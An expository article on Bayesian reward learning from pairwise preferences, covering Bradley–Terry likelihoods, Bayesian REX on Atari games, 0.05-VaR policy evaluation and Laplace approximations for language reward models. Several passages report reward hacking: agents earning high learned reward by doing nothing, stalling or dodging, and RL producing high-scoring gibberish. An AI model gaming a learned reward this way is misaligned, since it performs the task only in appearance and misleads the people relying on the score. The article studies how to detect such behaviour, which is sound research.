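# Bayesian posteriors over reward functions learned from preferences

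## Rewards learned from comparisons and the posterior over them

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The reward is easy to specify for chess or an Atari game, but nobody can write down a formula for how good a summary is or how considerate a piece of driving is. A common approach is to learn the reward from people by showing them two pieces of behaviour, asking which is better, and fitting a function whose scores agree with their answers. Researchers call each answer a comparison and the fitted function, usually a neural network, a reward model.

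Most reward models are a single network with one setting of its weights. The network gives a score to any input, familiar or not, and the score doesn't show when it is little better than a guess. Bayesian methods instead keep a probability distribution over reward functions, called the reward posterior, which is narrow where the comparisons determine the reward and wide where they don't. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) argues for this approach on the grounds that several settings of the weights usually make similar predictions on the training comparisons but may disagree on new inputs, and a single fitted network hides that disagreement.

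### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The link between scores and answers is almost always the Bradley–Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and Ernst Zermelo had studied a similar model in 1929, according to the history in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020). Give each item a score r. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

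P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the sigmoid formula by assuming that the rewards contain random noise with a logistic distribution of scale 1. The scale of 1 is a convention, and a different scale would change the probability for any nonzero lead.

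In control problems and games, people compare trajectories, meaning sequences of states that an agent passes through. The network scores single states, and the reward of a trajectory τ is the sum over its states, R(τ) = Σ R(s). Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, learned rewards for Atari games from ranked demonstrations, and wrote the probability that trajectory j beats trajectory i as

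P(τⱼ ≻ τᵢ) = e^(βR(τⱼ)) / (e^(βR(τᵢ)) + e^(βR(τⱼ))).

This is the same model with one extra parameter, the inverse temperature β. At β = 0 the labeller chooses at random, and as β grows the labeller picks the trajectory with the higher total reward almost every time. Multiplying these probabilities over all the comparisons gives the likelihood of the data set. Each label concerns an entire trajectory, perhaps thousands of steps long, so fitting the reward means dividing the total among the steps, and many divisions produce the same totals.

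For language models, the reward r(x, y) takes a prompt x and a complete response y, with no sum over steps. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, gives the usual training loss as the average over comparisons of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response the labeller preferred and y⁻ is the other one. The loss is 0.13 for a pair that the network ranks correctly by a margin of 2, and 2.13 if it ranks the pair wrongly by the same margin. Training with this loss is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, applied to reward differences that a large network computes.

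Once fitted, the reward model is used in place of the human judge. Brown and colleagues trained game-playing agents on the learned reward while hiding the game's own score. Language-model developers use algorithms such as PPO and GRPO, which adjust a model step by step towards higher-scoring responses, or they leave the model unchanged, draw n responses and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling). Some also filter training data by score. All of these methods select for high scores, so they also select for whatever the reward model overrates. Gleave and Irving cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning on a learned reward produced gibberish that scored highly. The usual remedy is to penalise drift from the original language model, but Gleave and Irving note that this may also hold back performance on the task.

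### Prior, likelihood, posterior

Write θ for the weights of the reward model and D for the comparisons. The prior p(θ) states how plausible each setting of the weights was before any comparison came in. A typical choice, which *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) also makes, is a Gaussian centred on zero, so that no feature of the behaviour starts out favoured. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the Bradley–Terry probability that θ gives to the labels people actually supplied. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

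p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) · p(θ).

The left-hand side is the posterior. The predictive distribution for a new comparison is the average of σ(r(A) − r(B)) over all settings of θ, weighted by their posterior probability. In practice, one estimates it by drawing perhaps a thousand reward functions from the posterior and averaging their predictions.

Ordinary training minimises the total Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty of λ/2 times the squared norm of the weights. This finds the most probable θ under a zero-mean Gaussian prior of precision λ, where a larger λ holds the weights closer to zero. This θ is called the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimate. It gives the location of the posterior's peak but not how quickly the probability falls away from it.

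A toy example shows why the rest of the distribution matters. Suppose there are only two candidate reward functions for a question-answering assistant, "prefers longer answers" and "prefers more correct answers". Each has prior probability 0.5 and assigns probability 0.9 to the label it favours. In each of the first ten comparisons, the longer answer is also the more correct one, so both hypotheses assign the same probability to every label and the posterior stays at 50/50. In the eleventh, the labeller picks a short correct answer over a long wrong one. The "correct" hypothesis gave that label probability 0.9 and the "longer" hypothesis gave it 0.1, so the posterior moves to 90/10 in favour of "correct".

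A single network trained on the first ten comparisons cannot represent the tie between length and correctness. How much it relies on each feature depends on its starting weights and on which feature is easier to learn. It may well give a long wrong answer a 0.9 probability of being preferred, or a 0.9 probability of being rejected.

The geometry is the same with more than two candidates. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where the reward is a weighted sum of several known scores. The likelihood of a comparison depends only on the difference between the two outputs' scores, which the paper calls a contrast. If a direction in weight space is orthogonal to every contrast, the comparisons give no direct information about it. Given the directions the data do inform, the posterior along that direction is the same as the prior. For example, ten pairs in which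 the winner leads by equal amounts on length and correctness constrain the sum of the two weights but give no direct information about their difference. So the number of comparisons does not by itself determine how wide the posterior is.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Before the eleventh label, the predictive probability that the short correct answer wins is 0.5. Someone who knew the reward function perfectly would also predict 0.5 if it scored the two answers equally. Gleave and Irving give the standard distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from irreducible randomness in how the data arise, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce. For a yes-or-no label, the variance is exactly the sum of these two parts, and *RewardUQ* gives the formula. The epistemic part is the variance of the predicted probability across plausible reward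 functions. The aleatoric part is the label's own variance under each reward function, averaged over those functions. The arithmetic below is for a pair in the toy case that sets length against correctness.

| Comparisons so far | Posterior on "correct" | Predicted chance that the short correct answer wins | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
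| Ten where the hypotheses agree | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| One more where they disagree | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Whether uncertainty about the reward is epistemic or aleatoric depends on the model that the researcher assumes. In the standard model the reward is a fixed function and only the labeller's choice is random, so any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. Other models make the reward random too, with a noise level that the network predicts for each response. Averaging over that noise moves the predicted preference probability towards 0.5. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) models both kinds of uncertainty, with random last-layer weights for the epistemic part and a random internal representation for the aleatoric part. "Reward uncertainty" can therefore mean either kind, and only the epistemic kind shrinks with more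 labels.

### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

A posterior over a couple of dozen weights is not very hard to sample. Shen and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) to sample posteriors over 16 to 29 weights, depending on the task. MCMC walks at random through weight space and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. In simulations, their nominal 90% intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. The simulated labels came from the same model and prior that the inference assumed, so these results test the inference procedure and are not evidence about human labellers.

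The method does not scale to deep networks. The posterior's normalizing constant is an integral over all the weights, and it has no closed formula. MCMC avoids the integral but has to recompute the likelihood for each setting of the weights it tries. Brown and colleagues point out that any change to the lower layers means running every compared trajectory through the network again. With twelve trajectories of 1,000 states each, trying 100,000 settings would take 1.2 billion passes, and a random walk in millions of dimensions probably needs far more than 100,000 steps. Fitting a Gaussian to the posterior is also impractical, because its covariance matrix needs an entry for every pair of weights, which is 10¹⁸ entries for a network with a billion weights.

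Every practical method therefore approximates the posterior. Some hold most of the network fixed and treat only the last layer as uncertain, or only a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen language model. Others replace the posterior with something easier to compute, such as the spread of predictions when random units are switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) or the disagreement among several separately trained networks (a deep ensemble). Restricting which weights are uncertain also restricts which reward functions the posterior can include. In the toy case, if the frozen layers do not represent correctness separately from length, no distribution over the last layer can give any probability to "prefers more correct answers".

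### What comparisons leave open

Even with unlimited comparisons, the exact posterior would not identify a single reward function, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards. Adding a constant to every reward for a given prompt changes no probability. Statisticians who rank a fixed list of items remove this ambiguity by convention; for example, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores to sum to zero. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) cautions that the classical theory for fixed lists does not carry over directly to a single network that scores every prompt–response pair. A language reward model has one free constant for each prompt, so the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

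These constants do not affect best-of-n sampling, which compares responses to one prompt, but they do affect filtering a whole data set. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, kept the top-scoring 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts. They then subtracted from each score the average reward of some reference responses to the same prompt, which preserves every ranking within a prompt. With this change, the average human helpfulness rating of the selected responses fell for all six open reward models in their main test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The largest drop was for a model trained on pairwise preferences, whose loss does not constrain the constants. The constants seem to carry useful information after training anyway, but the likelihood does not guarantee this.

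The additive constants can also distort estimates of uncertainty. If one network scores two responses 0 and 1 and another scores them 5 and 6, they predict the same preferences, yet the sample standard deviation of either response's reward across the networks is about 3.5. *RewardUQ* warns about this problem and adds a training term that pulls rewards towards zero. Measuring the spread of the difference between the two responses' rewards, which is zero here, avoids the problem.

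A constant added to every state's reward cancels in a comparison of two trajectories only when they are equally long. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that infinitely many Bradley–Terry comparisons between complete trajectories determine the reward up to two changes. The first is potential shaping, which adds reward for entering a state and subtracts it again when the agent leaves, so that every trajectory's total shifts by the same amount. The second is any change to the reward of transitions the agent can never reach. Neither affects which policy is best in that environment. If developers then use the reward in an environment with very different reachable states, the rewards it assigns there depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive biases.

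The labels also don't determine the scale of the reward. The reward and β appear only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves the probability of each label unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in games, where a careful player with little at stake looks like an erratic one with a lot at stake. If a labeller chooses one response over another 90% of the time, the gap in reward is 2.2 when β = 1 and 1.1 when β = 2. Most work sets β to 1, and estimating it takes a calibration reward, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains. Brown and colleagues instead fixed the length of the weight vector at 1 when comparing policies, while Shen and colleagues made the weights sum to 1 and inferred the noise level from the labels. A standard deviation of 0.5 on a reward is meaningful only once the scale is fixed, and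 a prior on the size of the weights is, in effect, also a prior on how noisy the labellers are.

Skalse and colleagues observe that a labeller who never erred would reveal only the order of the trajectories, whereas logistic errors also reveal how large the differences between them are, because such errors are more frequent when the difference is small. The sizes can be inferred this way only if real errors have the logistic form. The *Survey* also describes a variant in which the labeller follows the model 90% of the time and otherwise answers at random, which caps every probability at 0.95.

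Systematic labelling biases are worse than random errors. A labeller's preference for concise answers or familiar formats is consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, and *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the fitted reward includes that preference. More labels with the same bias would narrow the posterior around the wrong reward.

A good enough approximation to the posterior has three uses. Developers can judge a policy by its return under many plausible reward functions, for instance by the 5th percentile of those returns (the 0.05-VaR). They can discount a high score, in training or in best-of-n sampling, when plausible reward functions disagree about it. They can also choose more informative pairs to send to labellers, which matters because labelling is slow. Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take more than four years of full-time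 work.

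## Bayesian reward extrapolation

Brown and colleagues developed Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX) to infer a reward posterior for Atari games, where the agent sees only pixels. The method trains a neural network once on ranked demonstrations, freezes everything except the last layer, and then samples that layer's weights by MCMC. Drawing 100,000 samples takes minutes on a laptop. The older way of inferring a reward posterior would have taken more than a century to draw that many for one of these games.

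### Why Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning did not scale

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations by someone who is pursuing it. The Bayesian version, which dates from 2007, assumes that the demonstrator usually picks good actions and occasionally slips:

P(a | s, R) = e^(βQ(s,a)) / Σ_b e^(βQ(s,b)).

Here Q(s,a) is the total future reward, under the reward function R, of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. MCMC proposes a reward function, computes the probability of the demonstrated actions under it, and either moves to it or keeps the current one. Because Q depends on optimal behaviour under R, every proposal requires solving a new reinforcement learning problem. Brown and colleagues estimate that this takes more than ten hours of GPU training per sample for an Atari game. Researchers had therefore used the method only on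 small problems, often with a few hand-written features.

Bayesian REX replaces this likelihood with the Bradley–Terry likelihood of rankings. It tests a proposed reward function by adding up its rewards along each demonstration and checking how well the totals agree with the ranking. This requires no planning or access to the game. An earlier algorithm, T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), used the same likelihood to fit a single reward function, while Bayesian REX infers a posterior over reward functions.

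A drawback of Bayesian REX is that it needs demonstrations of varying quality and someone to rank them, whereas Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning can work from a few good demonstrations with no labels.

### Learning the features

In the Atari experiments, the demonstrations were 12 games played by a partly trained PPO agent. Brown and colleagues ranked them by the true game score, which gives 66 pairs whose labels contain no human error. They hid the score and the number of lives from the learner.

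The network takes four consecutive greyscale frames and compresses them into 64 numbers, the features φ(s). One could train it with the ranking loss alone, but with only 12 demonstrations the features may overfit to whatever happens to separate those particular games. Brown and colleagues therefore added four tasks that need no labels:

- Inverse dynamics: predict which action the agent took between two consecutive states. This requires features that track the agent's own movement.
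- Forward dynamics: predict what follows from the current features and the action, repeated over five steps. This captures short-term changes in the game.
- Temporal distance: predict how many steps separate two states from the same demonstration. This captures longer-term progress.
- Autoencoding: reconstruct the frames from the features, which discourages the network from throwing away parts of the screen that the other tasks ignore.

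The ranking loss and all the tasks except autoencoding use just one layer on top of the features. The aim is to store useful information in a form that a weighted sum can read, since a weighted sum is all that the last layer computes. Training consists of one pass over 60,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 steps long, cut from the same 12 demonstrations. (Enduro, a racing game, uses subsampled full-length demonstrations.)

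An ablation shows how much the choice of tasks matters. For each case, the table gives the true game score of an agent trained on the learned reward, using the better of the posterior mean and the MAP estimate.

| Game | Ranking loss only | Unlabelled tasks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,276 | 180 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 410 | 367 | 393 |
| Enduro | 479 | 0 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 675 | 683 | 735 |
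| Space Invaders | 1,482 | 396 | 1,119 |

The unlabelled tasks alone fail badly on three games, presumably because features that predict frames well don't necessarily make the score easy to recover. Adding these tasks to the ranking loss clearly helps on Beam Rider and hurts on Space Invaders. The differences on the other three games are small, so the evidence for including the extra tasks comes mostly from Beam Rider.

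### Sampling the last layer

After pretraining, the reward of a state is R(s) = w·φ(s), where only the 64 weights in w remain uncertain. The return of a demonstration is then

R(τ) = Σ w·φ(s) = w·Φ(τ), with Φ(τ) = Σ φ(s).

The vector Φ(τ) does not depend on w, so it can be computed once per demonstration and stored. The likelihood of the whole ranking is a product of terms σ(β w·(Φ(τⱼ) − Φ(τᵢ))), one for each pair in which τⱼ beat τᵢ. Brown and colleagues then run Metropolis sampling, the simplest form of MCMC:

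1. Start from a random weight vector of length 1.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.005 to every weight and rescale the result to length 1. (For Seaquest the standard deviation is 0.05.)
3. Divide the likelihood times prior of the new vector by that of the current one.
4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below the ratio, move to the new vector, and otherwise record the current one again.

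They set β to 1, ran 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every 20th after that, which leaves about 9,750 reward functions.

The prior is flat over vectors w of length 1, except that it rules out any reward function that gives the worst demonstration a negative return. (The formula in the appendix would rule out every reward function, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.) Brown and colleagues describe this as a harmless shift in the range of returns. But because the length of w is fixed and the reward has no free constant, it removes exactly half of the candidate vectors. Since better demonstrations should have higher returns than the worst one, the remaining reward functions tend to give a positive reward per step, which favours long episodes.

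Caching makes the sampling fast. With 12 demonstrations of 1,000 states each, it cuts the number of network passes from the 1.2 billion needed to sample every weight to 12,000. Each proposal then takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications, or about 77 million for all 100,000. Brown and colleagues generated 100,000 samples with 66 preferences in about five minutes on a laptop's processor, without using its GPU. That time excludes pretraining the features and training an agent on the resulting reward, both of which ran on a GPU.

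### Comparison with the older method

Brown and colleagues checked how much worse the faster-to-compute likelihood performs on problems small enough for both methods. They generated 100 random 6×6 gridworlds, in which an agent moves between squares marked by four binary features, and measured the policy loss, which is how far the policy trained on the posterior mean reward falls short of the optimal one.

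| Method and data | 2 demos | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL, optimal demonstrations | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX, ranked random behaviour | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian IRL, random behaviour | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Bayesian REX, optimal demonstrations ranked above random behaviour | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

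With ten or more demonstrations, ranked random wandering is as informative as the same number of perfect demonstrations. Two ranked demonstrations give only one comparison, which explains the poor result in the first column. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL in the table) does not improve with more random behaviour, because its likelihood assumes the wandering is an attempt to do well. A variant that labels some demonstrations good and others bad had a loss of at least 0.84 with 20 demonstrations, compared with 0.006 for Bayesian REX.

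The last row is the least favourable to Bayesian REX. When all the demonstrations are optimal, the only comparisons are "expert beats random", and Bayesian REX's loss levels off at 0.034. The rankings came from the true reward and the sampler assumed a very reliable labeller (β = 50), so the experiment doesn't test noisy labels.

### Scores on five Atari games

For each game, Brown and colleagues trained one PPO agent on the posterior mean reward and another on the MAP reward, and recorded each agent's true score. GAIL, in the last column, is an imitation method that trains an agent to match the demonstrator's states and actions.

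| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, mean | Bayesian REX, MAP | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 | 370 |

Both versions beat the best demonstration on every game, and the mean reward beats T-REX on three of the five. An appendix table swaps the mean and MAP labels, but separate policy evaluations for Enduro and Space Invaders agree with the labeling used here.

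The comparison with T-REX is less direct than it looks. The T-REX scores come from an earlier paper, whose agents received rewards passed through a sigmoid, whereas the Bayesian REX agents received raw rewards. The reported spread is also over 30 games played by a trained agent, so it doesn't show how much the score would change if the agent were trained again. The table mostly shows that limiting the posterior to 64 weights doesn't ruin the reward. It provides little evidence about the uncertainty, because the mean of many linear reward functions is another linear reward function with the averaged weights, and an agent trained on it gets no information about the posterior's spread.

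### Judging policies by the 5th percentile

To evaluate a policy, Brown and colleagues play 100 games with it, average the summed features to get a vector Φ(π), and compute w·Φ(π) for every sampled w. One set of games therefore gives thousands of plausible returns. Their average is the predicted return, and their 5th percentile is the 0.05-VaR, which reflects the spread of the samples. The units are arbitrary, so these returns are useful only for comparing policies.

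They tested this on four checkpoints of an agent trained on the true score, from A (weakest) to D (strongest), and on a policy that does nothing. In some games, doing nothing keeps the episode going until the emulator stops it after about 100,000 steps, with a score of zero. The do-nothing policy is therefore a simple test of whether the posterior can expose reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns a high learned reward without doing the task. For Seaquest and Breakout, they then added ranked rollouts of the problem policies and sampled from the posterior again.

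| Game | Policy | True score | Steps | Mean | 0.05-VaR | Mean after added rankings | 0.05-VaR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | A | 481 | 1,373 | 17.1 | 7.9 | – | – |
| | D | 2,587 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 31.5 | – | – |
| | Do nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | – | – |
| Seaquest | A | 339 | 1,078 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| | D | 888 | 2,265 | 55.8 | 25.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| | Do nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | −321.7 | −578.2 |
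| Breakout | A | 2 | 203 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| | D | 41 | 1,021 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| | MAP-trained | 401 | 8,780 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| | Do nothing | 0 | 7,000 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

Beam Rider is the successful case. The policy that does nothing has the highest predicted mean, and someone with only a single fitted reward might well have chosen it, but its 0.05-VaR is far below even policy A's.

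On Seaquest the method fails. The do-nothing policy gets by far the best mean and the best 0.05-VaR, 842.5 against 25.3 for policy D. Dividing the predicted returns by the episode lengths suggests why. The predicted reward per step is 0.023 for policy A, 0.025 for policy D and 0.025 for doing nothing, so the learned reward is close to a constant for each step survived, and the sampled reward functions largely agree on this. The demonstrations were consistent with such a reward because better players also survived longer. Adding one ranked 3,000-step rollout of the do-nothing policy gave that policy a strongly negative predicted return. The new posterior still doesn't order the good policies correctly, as it predicts a slightly lower return for D than for B, although D scores higher.

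A low 0.05-VaR doesn't necessarily mean a policy is bad. In Breakout, the MAP-trained policy initially had the lowest 0.05-VaR but the highest score in the table, 401 points. No demonstration scored above 32, so the posterior had no evidence on whether knocking out the upper rows of bricks is good, and its uncertainty was reasonable. Choosing by 0.05-VaR would have meant rejecting this policy and favoring doing nothing (1.0) over policy A (0.5). Brown and colleagues then ranked one rollout of the MAP-trained policy above the original 12 demonstrations and one do-nothing rollout below them, and the resulting posterior ordered every policy correctly.

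On Enduro and Space Invaders, where doing nothing does not prolong the game, both the 0.05-VaR and the predicted mean rank all seven tested policies exactly by true score. Across the five games, the 0.05-VaR clearly corrected a serious mistake in the mean only on Beam Rider. The added rankings fixed the errors on Seaquest and Breakout, but this method requires someone to have spotted the bad policy first. Brown and colleagues also ran these tests on an ensemble and a dropout version, with mixed results across games.

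A policy trained against the learned reward is a harder test than a policy that does nothing, because training exploits errors in the reward. In a further Beam Rider experiment, Brown and colleagues compared 2,000-step stretches of three policies. One, trained on the true score, earned 2,135 points and had a 0.05-VaR of 19.5. The MAP policy from Bayesian REX earned 649 points and had a 0.05-VaR of 38.1. The lower bound therefore ranked the MAP policy above the one trained on the true score, though it earned less than a third as many points. The bound correctly ranked the third policy last. That policy, a hack from an earlier version of the method, moved the ship left and right between the enemies' lines of fire and earned 2 points.

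### What the method depends on

If the pretrained features miss something the ranking depends on, sampling over the 64 weights cannot recover it, and the intervals will not widen to reflect the gap. Brown and colleagues list detecting a missing feature as future work. The method also uses the same 12 ranked demonstrations both to train the features and to infer the weights, which probably makes the posterior narrower than it should be.

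Results from an earlier version of the method suggest how sensitive it is to such details as the training of the features. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, took their features from a network trained on the ranking loss alone. On Beam Rider their agents scored 879 with the mean reward and 1,843 with the MAP reward, while both agents in the later paper scored more than 5,500. On Enduro the best policy, which scored 570 points, had a lower 0.05-VaR than a policy that scored 8. Brown and Niekum suspected that the features had overfitted to the rankings. Overfitting can't fully explain the Beam Rider scores, since the later paper's ablation scored about 4,000 with the ranking loss alone. The later paper also changed the norm of the weights, the prior and the length of the chain.

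**The number of demonstrations.** The 66 preferences enter the likelihood only through differences between 12 vectors, which span at most 11 directions in the 64-dimensional weight space. The prior's condition on the worst demonstration adds at most one more. In the other 52 or more directions, the data have no direct influence and the posterior follows the prior. This is probably also why the do-nothing policy on Beam Rider had such a low 0.05-VaR. If its features point partly in directions the rankings do not constrain, the sampled reward functions give slightly different rewards for each step, and these discrepancies add up over 99,994 steps.

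The intervals also assume that the chain has explored the posterior, and the published settings leave some doubt about that. In 64 dimensions, noise of 0.005 per weight moves the vector by about 0.04. Even if the sampler accepted every proposal, the chain would need roughly 1,250 steps to reach a position mostly independent of an earlier one in the unconstrained directions. A run of 200,000 steps would then contain only about 150 independent draws in those directions, and the 5th percentile would depend on the lowest eight or so. Brown and Niekum had earlier plotted three of the 65 weights in their Breakout chain and judged that they mixed rapidly. They used the same step size but scaled the weights so that their absolute values summed to 1, which makes a typical weight about eight times smaller and each step correspondingly larger by comparison. Their plots are therefore weak evidence about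 mixing in the later version.

A return is a sum over steps, so a small positive reward per step gives a large return to any policy that survives long enough. Brown and colleagues saw this in Space Invaders when one of them played deliberately bad games. A game spent hiding behind a barrier without shooting scored 0 but lasted 938 steps, and its predicted return was 83.0. A game in which the player shot only the aliens in two columns scored 315 in 728 steps, and its predicted return was 56.2. When every game was cut to its first 600 steps, the three highest-scoring games had the highest predicted returns. Truncation is a reasonable check, but it doesn't fix the reward, and an agent trained on the full sum still has an incentive to stall.

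**Scale.** Fixing both the length of w and β at 1 sets the scale of the reward, and therefore how reliable the labels are assumed to be. On Beam Rider, for instance, policies A and B have predicted returns of 17.1 and 22.7. Under the posterior mean reward, a labeller would prefer a typical game by B to one by A with probability 0.996, although B's true score is less than 50% higher. The size of the features, a by-product of pretraining, determines this confidence. The procedure cannot learn from the data that the labeller is less reliable. This did no harm with error-free rankings, but it could make the posterior too narrow with human ones.

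### Later tests and extensions

The most direct test of the posterior is in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021). They ran Bayesian REX on two or three hand-written yes-or-no features, without any pretraining. In one task, a simulated robot must collect trash in a white area without straying into a grey border. Three comparisons did not settle whether the demonstrator cared about the trash or about being in the white area. The posterior mean gave the two about equal weight, and the agent trained on it collected 1.6 pieces of trash per episode.

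Javed and colleagues trained another agent on a blend of its average return and its return under the least favourable sampled reward functions, and it collected 8.4 pieces. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* had proposed this objective in 2020 for small discrete problems, and suggested in closing that deep Bayesian reward learning could supply the posterior it needs. In a second task, a robot arm had to reach a target, and none of the demonstrations entered one region of the table. The sampled weights for that region ranged from −1 to +1, as they should without evidence. Their mean happened to be positive, so the agent trained on the mean spent 13.5 steps per episode there, against 1.7 for the agent trained on the blend.

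In these tasks the posterior contained the right information, but averaging discarded it. The size of the gain is less certain, because Javed and colleagues report results for the trash task at the best setting of the blend. They also kept only 20 samples from the posterior, so the "worst 5%" of reward functions in that task was a single function.

Robotics researchers have kept the linear Bradley–Terry posterior but changed where the features come from. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) learns the features from preferences too, and uses a Metropolis sampler that adapts its proposals as it runs. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) updates the posterior after each user choice, starting from a uniform prior over the unit ball instead of its surface. A shorter weight vector gives smaller reward differences and choice probabilities closer to even,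 so with this prior the posterior carries some information about the user's reliability, which Bayesian REX fixes in advance.

Some evidence suggests that sampling every weight, instead of freezing the lower layers, would not help when comparisons are scarce. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) fitted a whole Bayesian network to a one-dimensional function using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more efficient relative of Metropolis sampling. After 100 noise-free comparisons, the fit was poor and the last layer's posterior was almost identical to its prior. With 2,000 comparisons, the posterior had moved well away from the prior and the fit was much better. Bayesian REX has far fewer comparisons than that and gets usable rewards because pretraining has already learned the lower layers.

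Maximising the ranking likelihood can select the wrong reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) constructs a one-step decision problem and a finite set of ranked demonstrations for which every reward function that maximises the T-REX likelihood rates the truly optimal action at least 1 lower than some alternative. A posterior built on the same likelihood could still give the correct reward function some probability, and a policy evaluation at the 5th percentile might then detect the risk. But the MAP estimate under a flat prior would have the same error, provided the prior doesn't exclude the maximisers.

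## Bayesian linear heads on language-model reward models

Bayesian REX needs a Markov chain because its prior, uniform over weight vectors of length 1, gives a posterior with no convenient formula. With a Gaussian prior, the posterior over the last layer's weights is nearly Gaussian, and one matrix inversion can replace the chain. This approximation is common for language-model reward models, where the last layer has hundreds or thousands of weights and a random walk through them would mix slowly.

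### The Laplace approximation for a linear head

A language reward model is usually a pretrained language model, the backbone, with one linear layer on top. The backbone turns a prompt x and a response y into a feature vector φ(x, y), and the linear layer computes the reward w·φ(x, y). In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) get the features by removing the last layer of a pretrained language model. They treat the features as known and fixed, so only w is uncertain. The prior on w is a zero-mean Gaussian with precision λ, so each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1/√λ.

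The feature difference is Δ = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B). A labeller prefers A with probability σ(w·Δ), where w·Δ is the margin. The penalised loss is convex with a single minimum, so an ordinary optimiser can find the MAP weights to any desired precision.

The Laplace approximation then supplies the spread. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, derive it by expanding the negative log posterior L around its minimum:

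L(w) ≈ L(w_MAP) + ½ (w − w_MAP)ᵀ H (w − w_MAP).

The first-order term vanishes because the slope is zero at the minimum. The posterior is proportional to e^(−L), and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian. So the approximate posterior has mean w_MAP and covariance H⁻¹, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. For Bradley–Terry comparisons with feature differences Δᵢ,

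H = Σᵢ σ′(w·Δᵢ) Δᵢ Δᵢᵀ + λI, with σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)).

Each comparison contributes an outer product ΔΔᵀ, which adds precision only along the direction of Δ. The factor multiplying it is 0.25 for a margin of 0, 0.105 for a margin of 2 and 0.018 for a margin of 4, so a near tie constrains the weights much more than a comparison with a large margin. The prior contributes λI, which adds the same precision in every direction.

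For a new pair, the margin has mean m = w_MAP·Δ and variance s² = ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ. The average of the sigmoid over this Gaussian has no closed form, but σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8)) is a standard approximation, accurate to about two decimal places. A larger s moves the predicted probability towards 0.5.

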